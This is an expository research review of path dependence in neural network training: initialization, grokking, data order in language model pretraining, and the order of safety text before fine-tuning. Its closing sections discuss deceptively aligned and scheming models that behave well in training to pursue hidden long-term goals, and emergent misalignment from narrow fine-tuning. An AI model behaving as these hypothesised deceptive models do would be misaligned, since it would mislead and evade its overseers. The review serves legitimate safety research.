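| 0.01 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

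Neither a small penalty nor a moderately higher learning rate did much alone, but together they nearly removed the spread. A standard, well-tuned ResNet recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed it completely. Das and colleagues tried this recipe only at the smallest and largest scales, and got 94.2% test accuracy at both.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues argue that epochs are the wrong unit for measuring how fast the effect of initialization fades. They explain why with a network that has one input, x, and two weights, u and v, and outputs u × v × x. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so gradient flow changes u² and v² at the same rate, and u² − v² stays constant. If a network starts at u = 3 and v = 1, this difference is still 8 after the network learns to output x, while for a network that starts with equal weights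 it is still 0. The two networks then compute the same function, but their weights differ permanently because of where they started.

Real training departs from gradient flow in ways that can erase this difference. The steps of SGD have a finite size, which changes the difference by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate η, and the part due to batch noise is also proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference exponentially. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the two rates no longer match, and the difference changes by an amount proportional to η itself. Adding up each effect over all the training steps gives three clocks:

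T_SGD = (1/b) × Σ η²

T_L2 = λ × Σ η

T_adapt = Σ η

We can compute these for one recipe that preserves the effect of starting scale and one that erases it. Das and colleagues trained on 40,000 images, so 300 epochs with batches of 128 take about 93,750 steps. For simplicity, we treat the learning rate as constant, although it fell in all runs except the 5,000-epoch ones.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and no penalty, T_SGD is 93,750 × 0.001² / 128, or about 0.0007, and T_L2 is zero. Training for 5,000 epochs raises T_SGD only to about 0.012, which explains why the extra training had so little effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.005, T_L2 is 0.005 × 93,750 × 0.01, or about 4.7. In the two-weight network, the difference shrinks by a factor of e^(−2T_L2), so less than 0.01% of it would remain. The spread for this recipe was 0.9 points.

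The results in the table support the weight decay clock. A learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.01 both give a T_L2 of 0.94. Their spreads were close, at 17.4 and 18.5 points, although the learning rates differed tenfold. But readings on different clocks are not comparable. A learning rate of 0.1 without a penalty gives a T_SGD of about 7.3, yet it left a spread of 8.1 points. The derivations cover linear networks, and Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organize their results rather than a complete theory of ResNets.

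Das and colleagues also conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the bias of random weights that Valle Pérez and Mingard studied. Their experiment only partly supports this. Mingard and colleagues found that larger starting weights weaken the bias toward simple functions, so the counting account can explain why networks with large starting weights generalized badly under SGD with a low learning rate. It explains less easily why other training recipes did well from the same starting weights. But Das and colleagues measured accuracy, not the complexity of the functions, so they can't show that those recipes restored a preference for simple ones.

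Starting scale is also only one kind of history, and it contains no information about the labels or about which feature the network learned first. A recipe could therefore erase it while preserving other effects of early training. In the earlier two-weight example with equally easy features, weight decay brings the total size of the weights to the same value from any start, but the ratio between the two features never changes. Liu and colleagues instead prepared networks by training on random labels, and a more strongly regularized recipe removed the effects of that as well. Nobody seems to have tested whether Das and colleagues' recipes would also make a network stop relying on a feature it had learned first.

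### How does grokking replace an early solution?

In grokking, a network moves away from a solution that already fits every training label. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number such as 113. It trains on some of the possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Lyu and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on a version of this task. It fitted all the training pairs within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed close to random guessing. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy suddenly rose to 100%.

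Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between two kinds of circuit. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training pairs, and a generalizing circuit computes the sum. As in the two-weight example, weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces the same scores with smaller weights. The network learns the memorizing circuit first because that takes fewer training steps. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, further training strengthens it and weakens the memorizing one.

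Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two ready-made circuits. Generalization was delayed when the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. That circuit never grew stronger when they made it less efficient, and the network generalized without delay when they made both circuits equally fast to learn.

The theory also predicts that memorizing is more efficient than generalizing below some critical dataset size. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it must store every new example, whereas a generalizing circuit already handles new examples. Marty and colleagues' compression account has a similar crossover, based on the number of bits rather than the size of the weights.

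Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers learning modular addition. They measured the efficiency of memorizing alone in networks trained on random labels, and of generalizing alone in networks trained on large datasets. As predicted, memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew, while generalizing networks needed weights of the same size.

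Two more predictions concern "ungrokking". Varma and colleagues trained a network on all possible pairs until it answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset of them. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the drop was sharp, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The fourth prediction was that some networks trained on datasets near the critical size would settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so, although the theory allows this result but does not require it.

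Grokking helps compare (a) and (b) because the solution that networks learn fastest is not the one that needs the smallest weights. In these experiments, networks ended up with the solution that needs smaller weights even when they learned it second. Ungrokking is close to a test of the reverse order, since the network learns the generalizing solution first and abandons it when memorizing the new dataset takes smaller weights. At least for this training recipe, the result favours (a)'s claim that the final solution doesn't depend on the order of learning. But simplicity here is measured by the size of the weights, and on a small dataset the solution with smaller weights is a list of memorized answers, which few people would call a simple feature.

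Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, possibly because each network found a different version of the same algorithm. Varma and colleagues regard the reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their explanation, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce that way. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar regularizing effect. They also note that realistic tasks involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so the change may be less abrupt than in modular addition.

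### When does the later solution take over?

Lyu and colleagues proved that grokking can occur and derived its timing for networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay. Suppose the starting weights are α times a fixed reference size. At first, weight decay shrinks them to about αe^(−λt) after time t without changing their direction much. While the weights are large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit all the labels, so the network stays in the lazy regime. It leaves that regime when the weights have shrunk to about the reference size, which happens at

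t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(α)

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch happens after about 4,600 units of time. Doubling the weight decay λ halves that time, and squaring the starting scale α doubles it. λt corresponds to Das and colleagues' weight decay clock, so the switch happens when that clock reaches ln(α), or about 4.6 here.

Lyu and colleagues trained the network with effective weights u_k² − v_k² on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, only three of which determined the label. The lazy solution spread its weight over many inputs and failed on new examples. After the switch, the network's test accuracy rose to 100%, because the later solution tends to use few inputs. Networks trained on modular addition without weight decay also eventually generalized perfectly, but the change was not sharp.

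More training can also make the solution worse. Lyu and colleagues also built a dataset in which the correct rule combined many inputs, and the early solution reached 100% test accuracy. Accuracy then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance, because later training favoured a solution with fewer inputs. They call this "misgrokking".

The proof assumes infinitely small steps and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It shows only that the later solution meets a necessary condition for having the largest margin. Still, it explains how a network can appear settled for a long time and then change abruptly, so a researcher who stopped training during the plateau could mistake the early solution for a permanent one.

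### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Transformers can also lose an early ability that generalizes well. In-context learning is the ability to work out an answer from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In-weights learning instead relies on associations stored in the weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) studied transformers trained on sequences that always contained an example relevant to the question, so in-context learning was enough to solve the training task. The models developed this ability but then slowly shifted to in-weights learning. An earlier experiment with the same setup missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

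The training loss kept falling throughout, so some error remained to drive the change, unlike in gradient starvation. Varma and colleagues note that in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it. They suggest that in-context learning is the more efficient solution when there is enough data. If so, weight decay would preserve it for the same reason that it removes memorizing circuits. Whether weight decay erases or preserves an early solution would then depend on which solution needs smaller weights.

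*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identifies simplified properties of the training data that lead in-context learning to emerge and then disappear. Their theory uses a model that chooses between an in-context and an in-weights predictor, and a full transformer trained on the same kind of data behaved similarly.

The two strategies may be linked, however, rather than separate competitors. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a hybrid strategy, which uses both stored associations and the context, eventually replaces in-context learning. The two share parts of their circuits. In their setup, in-context learning emerged quickly only if the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. Singh and colleagues used this understanding to find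 a setup in which in-context learning persisted.

### Do different routes lead to the same features?

If later training fully erased the effects of early training, networks that learned the same task in different ways should end up the same. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. The training setups differed only in the scale of the starting weights, and larger weights led to grokking.

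One task was to classify pictures of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbouring magnets mostly agree in the ordered state and point at random in the disordered state. A network can use the energy, which depends on how many neighbours disagree, or the magnetization, the number pointing up minus the number pointing down. Networks that took either route came to rely on the energy. In modular addition, both kinds of network represented the numbers as waves, with most neurons responding mainly to a single frequency.

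The efficiency of the encoding differed more. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights in each trained network to zero and measured how many they could remove before accuracy fell. In modular addition, networks that learned steadily from small starting weights could lose far more weights than those that grokked. In one setting with stronger weight decay, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5%. The advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and the Ising networks showed no clear relationship. The talk adds handwritten digits as a third task and reports efficiency differences of up to tenfold.

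The route therefore changed how the networks encoded the feature but not which feature they used, although the Ising experiment strongly favored that feature. Manning-Coe and colleagues wanted a single dominant feature to compare, so they included ordered pictures with unusually low magnetization, which a network relying on magnetization would misclassify. Without those pictures, the two features would predict the labels almost equally well, and the same experiment could test whether the route affects which one a network uses.

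## Does the order of data matter when language models are pretrained?

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Most models go through the collection only once, so the order of the text determines what a model sees early on, when its weights are changing fastest. The learning rate also usually falls during training, so later text causes smaller changes to the weights. Researchers found lasting effects when they suppressed an early attention pattern in BERT, but that experiment did not vary the order of the text.

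### How much do runs differ when only the seed changes?

Ordinary variation between training runs is the baseline for judging an effect of data order. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *PolyPythias*, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on a text collection called the Pile. They added nine runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's seed set both the starting weights and the order of the text.

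Models of the same size developed similarly across runs. Their performance began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000, and by about step 10,000 they had encoded most of the grammatical information they ever would. Final accuracy also varied little, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss jumped during training. The weight statistics of these two runs became abnormal long before accuracy fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final performance reliably.

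Individual answers agreed less well than overall scores. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of one reference run, using

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Some of the disagreement may come from small models guessing at questions they can't answer, so it doesn't show that the runs learned different rules.

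Two different grammar rules can fit the same data. To turn "The dog has eaten" into a question, a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Has the dog eaten?", but they give different results for "The dog that can swim has eaten". The first rule uses only word order and wrongly moves "can", while the second uses the sentence's hierarchical structure and correctly moves "has".

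In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin and colleagues report that on some mixtures of training data, some runs learn a simple rule and others a hierarchical one. Like the split between fine-tuned BERT models, this supports the chance version of (c), but only for those mixtures. How much the seed matters depends on the data, so agreement between runs on one dataset is poor evidence that runs on another will agree.

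### What happens when English comes second?

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested the effect of early data more directly. They compared two networks of the same size, each trained in two phases. One begins with the target data, the data on which they will test it, and the other begins with something else. The second phase is the same for both and consists mostly of target data. They define primacy sensitivity as

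Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [loss with other data first − loss with target data first]

where N is the number of parameters, t is the number of training steps, and both losses are on the target data. A positive value means that starting with other data did lasting harm.

They first measured it in networks with two hidden layers that classified small images of digits, clothing or Japanese characters. The other data were real images with random labels. The first phase lasted 30,000 steps and the second 120,000, and every fourth step of the second phase used a new set of randomly labelled images. Narrow networks that started with random labels ended up much less accurate on the target task than those that started with the target. The gap shrank sharply as width increased and nearly disappeared in the widest networks.

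The narrow networks had mostly forgotten the early labels by the end, so the harm did not depend on remembering them. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a narrow network has to reuse hidden units already shaped by the early data, while a wide one can use others. In support, they found that in wider networks, the units most active on the early data overlapped less with those most active on the target data. This is a correlation, and it weakened when they counted only the most active units.

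They then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, some models were given only English, and others only computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model was given a mix of 75% English and 25% of the data from the other material. At all three sizes, the models that started with the other material finished with a higher loss on English than those that started with English.

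Harwani and Zheng's remedy, "exposure therapy", mixes in some of the later data from the start. Each training step has a 30% chance of replacing the scheduled batch with one from a fixed tenth of the English data. This lowered the English loss for every kind of early material. It also lowered the combined loss, which weights English and the other material equally.

### Was it the order or the amount of English?

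The models that started with English also read far more of it. The shares of training steps spent on English follow from the design:

| Training plan | First half | Second half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other material first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other material first, with exposure therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56.25% |

The English-first models therefore had 2.3 times as much training on the test language. The remedy also increases the amount of English, by 50%. It may improve the combined loss simply because it brings the training mixture closest to the equal weighting used in the test.

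The definition of primacy sensitivity avoids this problem by taking the limit of endless training, because extra training on English no longer matters once both models have learned all the English they can. Harwani and Zheng judged that each phase was long enough for the models to largely converge, but the runs were short. The largest model was trained on about 1.4 billion bytes, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, and the smallest on about 2.9 bytes per parameter. The 410-million-parameter Pythia models were trained on over 700 tokens per parameter, and a token is usually several bytes. Harwani and Zheng's models could probably still have improved with more English, regardless of its order.

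A further experiment suggests that the amount of practice isn't all that matters. It reversed the roles, so that 100-million-parameter models were trained on English first and the other material second, with no English in the second half. The remedy then raised the other material's share from 50% to 65%. The loss fell for German and Finnish but hardly changed for code and mathematics. However, the extra practice came from repeating a small part of the data, which probably helps less than new text.

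A falling learning rate schedule explained much of the harm in the blurred-image experiments, but it can't explain this gap. Harwani and Zheng did not reset the learning rate between phases, but they held it constant after the first 1,000 steps, so the nominal rate was no lower when training on English began. The effective rate may still have fallen, because without weight decay the models' weights could keep growing. So even if order causes part of the gap, adding weight decay or raising the learning rate when training on English begins might remove that part, as similar changes did in image networks.

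A better test would keep the totals equal. One model could get the 37.5% of English spread evenly through training, and another could get the same English only in the second half, so any remaining difference between them would come from order.

### The same text in different orders

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models on the same text in different orders. They divided the Pile into passages of 2,048 tokens and trained each model on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores, which measured the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They trained models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, in all four orders, and a model with 1 billion parameters in two.

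To compare the course of training, Elgaar and Amiri computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five phases. The runs in all four orders passed through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in them. This is limited evidence against path dependence. The comparison used only the smallest models, and five phases describe training so coarsely that two models could pass through the same ones and still learn different rules. The learning rate schedule was also the same for every order and may have driven much of the shared pattern.

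Order made more difference to how stable training was. One measure was the gradient noise scale,

noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient between batches. In models of up to 70 million parameters, it was often higher with random order, particularly late in training. In models of up to 160 million, random order also led to a late change in the output layer that Elgaar and Amiri associate with running out of capacity. These differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters.

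The different data orders gave similar results after 10 to 60 billion tokens. The results diverged only later, when the loss of the small models trained in random order began to rise again. Wu and colleagues found the reverse with images, where order mattered only in short runs. The findings may differ because the small language models were running out of capacity.

Some grammatical abilities also depended on order. Sorting by ascending verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri repeated runs with different seeds only for the two smallest sizes, so some of these differences could be due to chance. When they trained a small model in descending order of verb variety, much of the accuracy gain disappeared,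 so the direction of the sorting matters.

Sorting by any of these scores also changed the point in training at which different sources appeared. For example, sorting by word frequency put much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late. The experiment shows that order had an effect, but it can't separate the effect of the language's difficulty from that of its source, or the effect of what came first from that of what came last.

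### What a model reads last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that the last data before a new stage of training can have an effect of their own. They made six copies of a partly trained model, OLMo-2-1B, after 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all the copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

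After fine-tuning, the web and safety copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Lu and colleagues then trained both on the same pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimization. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. When they instead used reinforcement learning to train the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both copies learned the task equally well, but refusals again fell more in the web copy (16.9 points) than in the safety copy (6.1).

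The safety text helped preserve refusals only when it came last. In a further test, two copies read the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, refusals later fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on three sets of harmful requests. When it came first, they fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about as much as in copies that had read only web text. Because both copies read the same text, this is a much cleaner test of order than the comparison of English-first models with the others.

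The models' histories affected how they responded to new training, although standard tests had shown almost no difference between them. This is path dependence, but the more recent text had the greater influence, which is the opposite of primacy bias. Both kinds of text arrived after 49 billion tokens, so the path dependence came from late data, and the experiment can't show whether the early phase has lasting effects.

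The protection weakened as the model's earlier training grew longer. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of final text followed 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 when they followed 504 billion, and 0.5 when they followed about 4 trillion. The middle figure is uncertain because results varied a lot between seeds. Shortening the final text also weakened the protection. After the first 49 billion tokens, 50 million still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. The protected model lost about 0.9 points of general ability and refused more harmless requests, so the surviving effect was a broad tendency to refuse.

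### When do training data have the most influence?

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured influence at every stage of pretraining without rerunning it. They defined the contribution of a batch of text as the amount by which its update brings the weights closer to their final values:

contribution = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

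where θ_t and θ_(t+1) are the weights before and after the update, and θ* is the final weights. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution of an example peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000, well after the early phase. Near the end of training, 8% to 10% of examples pushed the weights away from their final values. Literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical text relatively more later.

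These results don't show that early data matter less for the outcome. The contributions from all steps add up to the squared distance between the starting and final weights, so the measure divides that total among the steps and takes the final weights as given. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, a tiny change to one weight at the start sent a network to a different basin, but this measure would assign almost no contribution to that change. Nishida and colleagues also note that their analysis doesn't establish what would have happened with different data.

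They also compared runs with different seeds and concluded that changing the data order affected these patterns somewhat more than changing the starting weights did. That comparison now looks unreliable. It used PolyPythias models that supposedly differed only in their starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the released models had not used different starting weights, so near-identical results from them would be unsurprising.

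### Do traces of the starting weights survive pretraining?

Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with different starting weights to study subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's preference from seemingly unrelated data. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers and checked whether it had become more likely to name the same animal. Earlier work had suggested that the preference transfers only if the teacher and student started from the same weights.

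In Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some transfer occurred even when teacher and student shared neither starting weights nor data order, but it was more common and stronger when they shared starting weights. The table gives the proportion of students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase in probability among those students, in percentage points.

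| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

This suggests that the random starting weights still affect the model after 143,000 steps of pretraining, and that data order has a weaker lasting effect. Tang and colleagues designed the comparison to test whether transfer occurs at all, so the effect sizes are only a rough guide. The pattern did not hold in OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters, where 37% of students exceeded every control when they shared only the starting weights with their teacher, and 48% did when they shared only the training collection. When students learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent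 advantage.

A trace of this kind could show up in how a model encodes a feature but not in what the model does in ordinary use. For example, networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily computed the same property in different ways.

### Does scale weaken the effects of order?

When the amount of training is fixed, larger models seem less sensitive to data order. Harwani and Zheng found this in image networks, and in Elgaar and Amiri's language models, the differences between orderings narrowed as the models grew. Harwani and Zheng's language model experiments don't test this, because the larger models also trained for longer. They interpret the gap that remained at 1 billion parameters as a sign that those models still lacked the capacity for their data, but the unequal amounts of English could equally explain it.

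Scale can also mean longer training. Lu and colleagues kept the number of parameters the same and found that a fixed amount of late text mattered less after more pretraining. Developers usually increase model size and data together. None of these experiments manipulated the order of pretraining data in a model with more than about 1 billion parameters. Larger models aren't more stable in every respect, since the only two PolyPythias runs that went wrong were at the largest size.

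Of these results, the consistency between seeds has the most support. *PolyPythias* appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, and Elgaar and Amiri found similar phases, though in the same family of models and with the same method. Five others each rest on a single preprint from 2026: the lasting harm from training on other material before English, the narrowing of order effects in larger Pythia models, the influence of the last text before fine-tuning, the mid-training peak in contribution, and the trace of the starting weights.

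## What does the dispute mean for predicting the goals of trained AI systems?

In one experiment, a network learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a gold coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training, and the network learned to go right rather than to go to the coin. Both goals fitted the training levels, just as colour and shape both fit the labels in the running case. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about the same ambiguity in more capable systems. If several goals lead to the same behaviour in training, researchers can't tell from that behaviour which one a system has. If simplicity determines the goal, every run should produce the simplest one that fits, whereas if early learning determines it, the goal should depend on what the system learned first.

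*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) applies both views to deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training only because this helps them pursue a different goal later. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of grokking and the sampling results of Mingard and colleagues, but he thought the differences between fine-tuned BERT models were evidence for high path dependence. An audience member noted that the grokking in his example depended on weight decay, so it may be better evidence about that training recipe than about networks in general.

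### Three models that behave the same in training

Hubinger assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. In the coin game, for example, developers could keep moving the coin until going right no longer works. He compares three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in such training.

| Kind of model | What it pursues | Why it behaves well in training |
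|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The intended goal, which is built into it | It already has the right goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever its developers want | It has an accurate pointer to what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | An unrelated long-term goal | Good behaviour now lets it pursue that goal later |

A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother rather than a built-in description of her, so if it sees a person first, it will follow the person.

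### If the path matters

For a world with high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many changes gradient descent would need to make to reach each kind of model, and how much each change would improve performance. His argument has six steps:

1. Early in training, the model acquires proxies, which are rough goals that work fairly well, such as going right.
2. Better proxies and better knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent improves them together.
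3. The model therefore understands its own training before its proxies are perfect. Internal alignment would require the opposite order, so Hubinger thinks it unlikely.
4. The model now knows more about what its developers want than its proxies reflect, and using this knowledge would improve performance.
5. A pointer would let the model use it, but every inaccuracy in the pointer costs performance, and removing them all takes many changes.
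6. Turning the proxies into long-term goals is a much simpler change. A model that pursues coins over the long term, and understands its training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

After the last step, performance no longer depends on which long-term goal the model has, so no error remains to change that goal. An early proxy would then become permanent, much as an early feature persists under (b). Hubinger makes an exception for regularization, which could matter a lot because weight decay removed the early feature in the two-weight example.

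The sixth step is the hardest to assess because none of the experiments on shortcuts or learning order shows whether gradient descent can easily turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. Hubinger also considered only one plausible path to each kind of model, although there may be many. He thought training only to predict text was less likely to produce deception because that objective is so simple.

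### If only the end point matters

For a world with low path dependence, Hubinger compares how many bits each model takes to describe. He assumes all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in their goals. An internally aligned model has to contain the full intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an exact pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. Simplicity therefore favours deception more as the intended goal gets more complex, because the deceptive model's description stays the same length.

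If each extra bit of complexity halves a model's probability, as in the simplest form of Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound, a deceptive model that is 10 bits simpler than an alternative is about 1,000 times as likely. Hubinger thinks developers might overcome a 10-bit disadvantage with a modest change to training, but that a 10,000-bit one might require a fundamentally different method. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

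A preference for fast computation would work against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to conclude that it should play along. Hubinger doubts this will help much. In the translation experiment he cites, the smallest models that fitted the training data generalized worst, so developers have a reason to use larger models that can do more computation.

A commenter objected that to follow the training objective, a deceptive model needs a pointer to it within its knowledge as well as its own goal, which could cancel its advantage in simplicity. In the talk, Hubinger answers a similar question by arguing that each time the model runs, it can work out what training rewards without storing the answer in its weights. This makes the model slower instead of more complex, but only if its general planning ability is enough to find the answer.

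Hubinger predicts deception under both high and low path dependence, so the dispute doesn't change his overall forecast, but it does change which goal he expects a deceptive model to have. With high path dependence, the goal comes from an early proxy and may differ between runs. With low path dependence, it should be a simple goal that similar runs share. Hubinger calls his account a simplified story and expects real systems to be a mixture of the two cases.

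### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, which is deceptive alignment as a way to gain power, also separates arguments about the path of training from arguments about the final model. The path arguments are that a model might acquire a long-term goal before it starts to play along with training, or that gradient descent might move it to the nearest goal that earns high reward, which could well be one that leads to scheming because so many goals do. Scheming also makes sense only if the goal survives later training. Carlsmith thought simplicity probably gave schemers only a small advantage, because a model that already understands the intended goal may need few extra bits to adopt it.

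Carlsmith gave more weight to a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, in which we should expect an X if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are goals that would lead a model to scheme. A strict version treats every goal as equally likely. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which the large number of such goals is a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously.

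Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks often succeed on both. Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks generalized better than a learner that picked fitting functions at random. We therefore can't predict much from the number of possible goals unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one.

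One reply was that networks generalize well today because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming. This is only partly convincing because, although researchers did choose the architectures, even untrained networks favour simple functions. Hubinger's version of the counting argument avoids the objection more directly because it weights models by simplicity instead of counting them equally. But it depends on how many bits each goal takes to describe inside a real network, which nobody has measured.

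### Checks, interventions and reproducibility

In their 2022 proposal, Hebbar and Hubinger pointed out that strong path dependence would make it more useful to inspect a model partway through training. If the model answered honestly at that stage, for example, it would probably continue to do so. With weak path dependence, a more efficient circuit could replace the one producing honest answers late in training, even if that circuit had seemed stable. The effects of early interventions would also be less likely to last.

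In Hubinger's account, early inspection also helps because a model that has only proxies isn't yet deceptive, so developers could examine and correct them. If they waited until the model was deceptive and then trained it against the deception they found, they might only make its deception harder to detect.

Strong path dependence would make results harder to reproduce. A laboratory might have to copy another's training procedure very closely to get an equally safe model. This would matter less if safety and capability depended on the same details, since a laboratory that changed them would also lose capability. Strong path dependence would also make it harder to design a training process that reliably favours, say, small circuits.

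Developers may have some control over this trade-off through the training recipe they choose. In principle, they could preserve a good early model and erase a bad one, but the experiments behind this idea measured accuracy and features, not goals.

### Why does narrow fine-tuning have broad effects?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a real case in which several rules fit the training data, since the model could learn only to write bad code or to be harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. If that holds widely, it would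 help explain why fine-tuning so often produces the general solution.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a less harmful solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or repeatedly raised and lowered it. No schedule produced a clearly less misaligned model with an equal or lower training loss. This suggests low path dependence, but the evidence covers only one model and dataset, and every run started from the same pretrained model. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem.

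*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) questions whether there is a single general solution. In the models tested, which had 14 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment was worse on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the fine-tuning data and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

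They also compared the directions in the models' internal activity that were associated with misaligned answers. In an OLMo model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those learned from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. So there may be several different "harmful in general" solutions, and an argument that compares just one of them with one narrow solution could be too simple.

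Li and colleagues could partly predict the result of fine-tuning from the original model, so the result seems to depend heavily on pretraining. But the predictions are imperfect. They reported the best-performing layer in each model, though many other layers gave similar results, and the automated harmfulness scores correlated with human scores at only 0.60.

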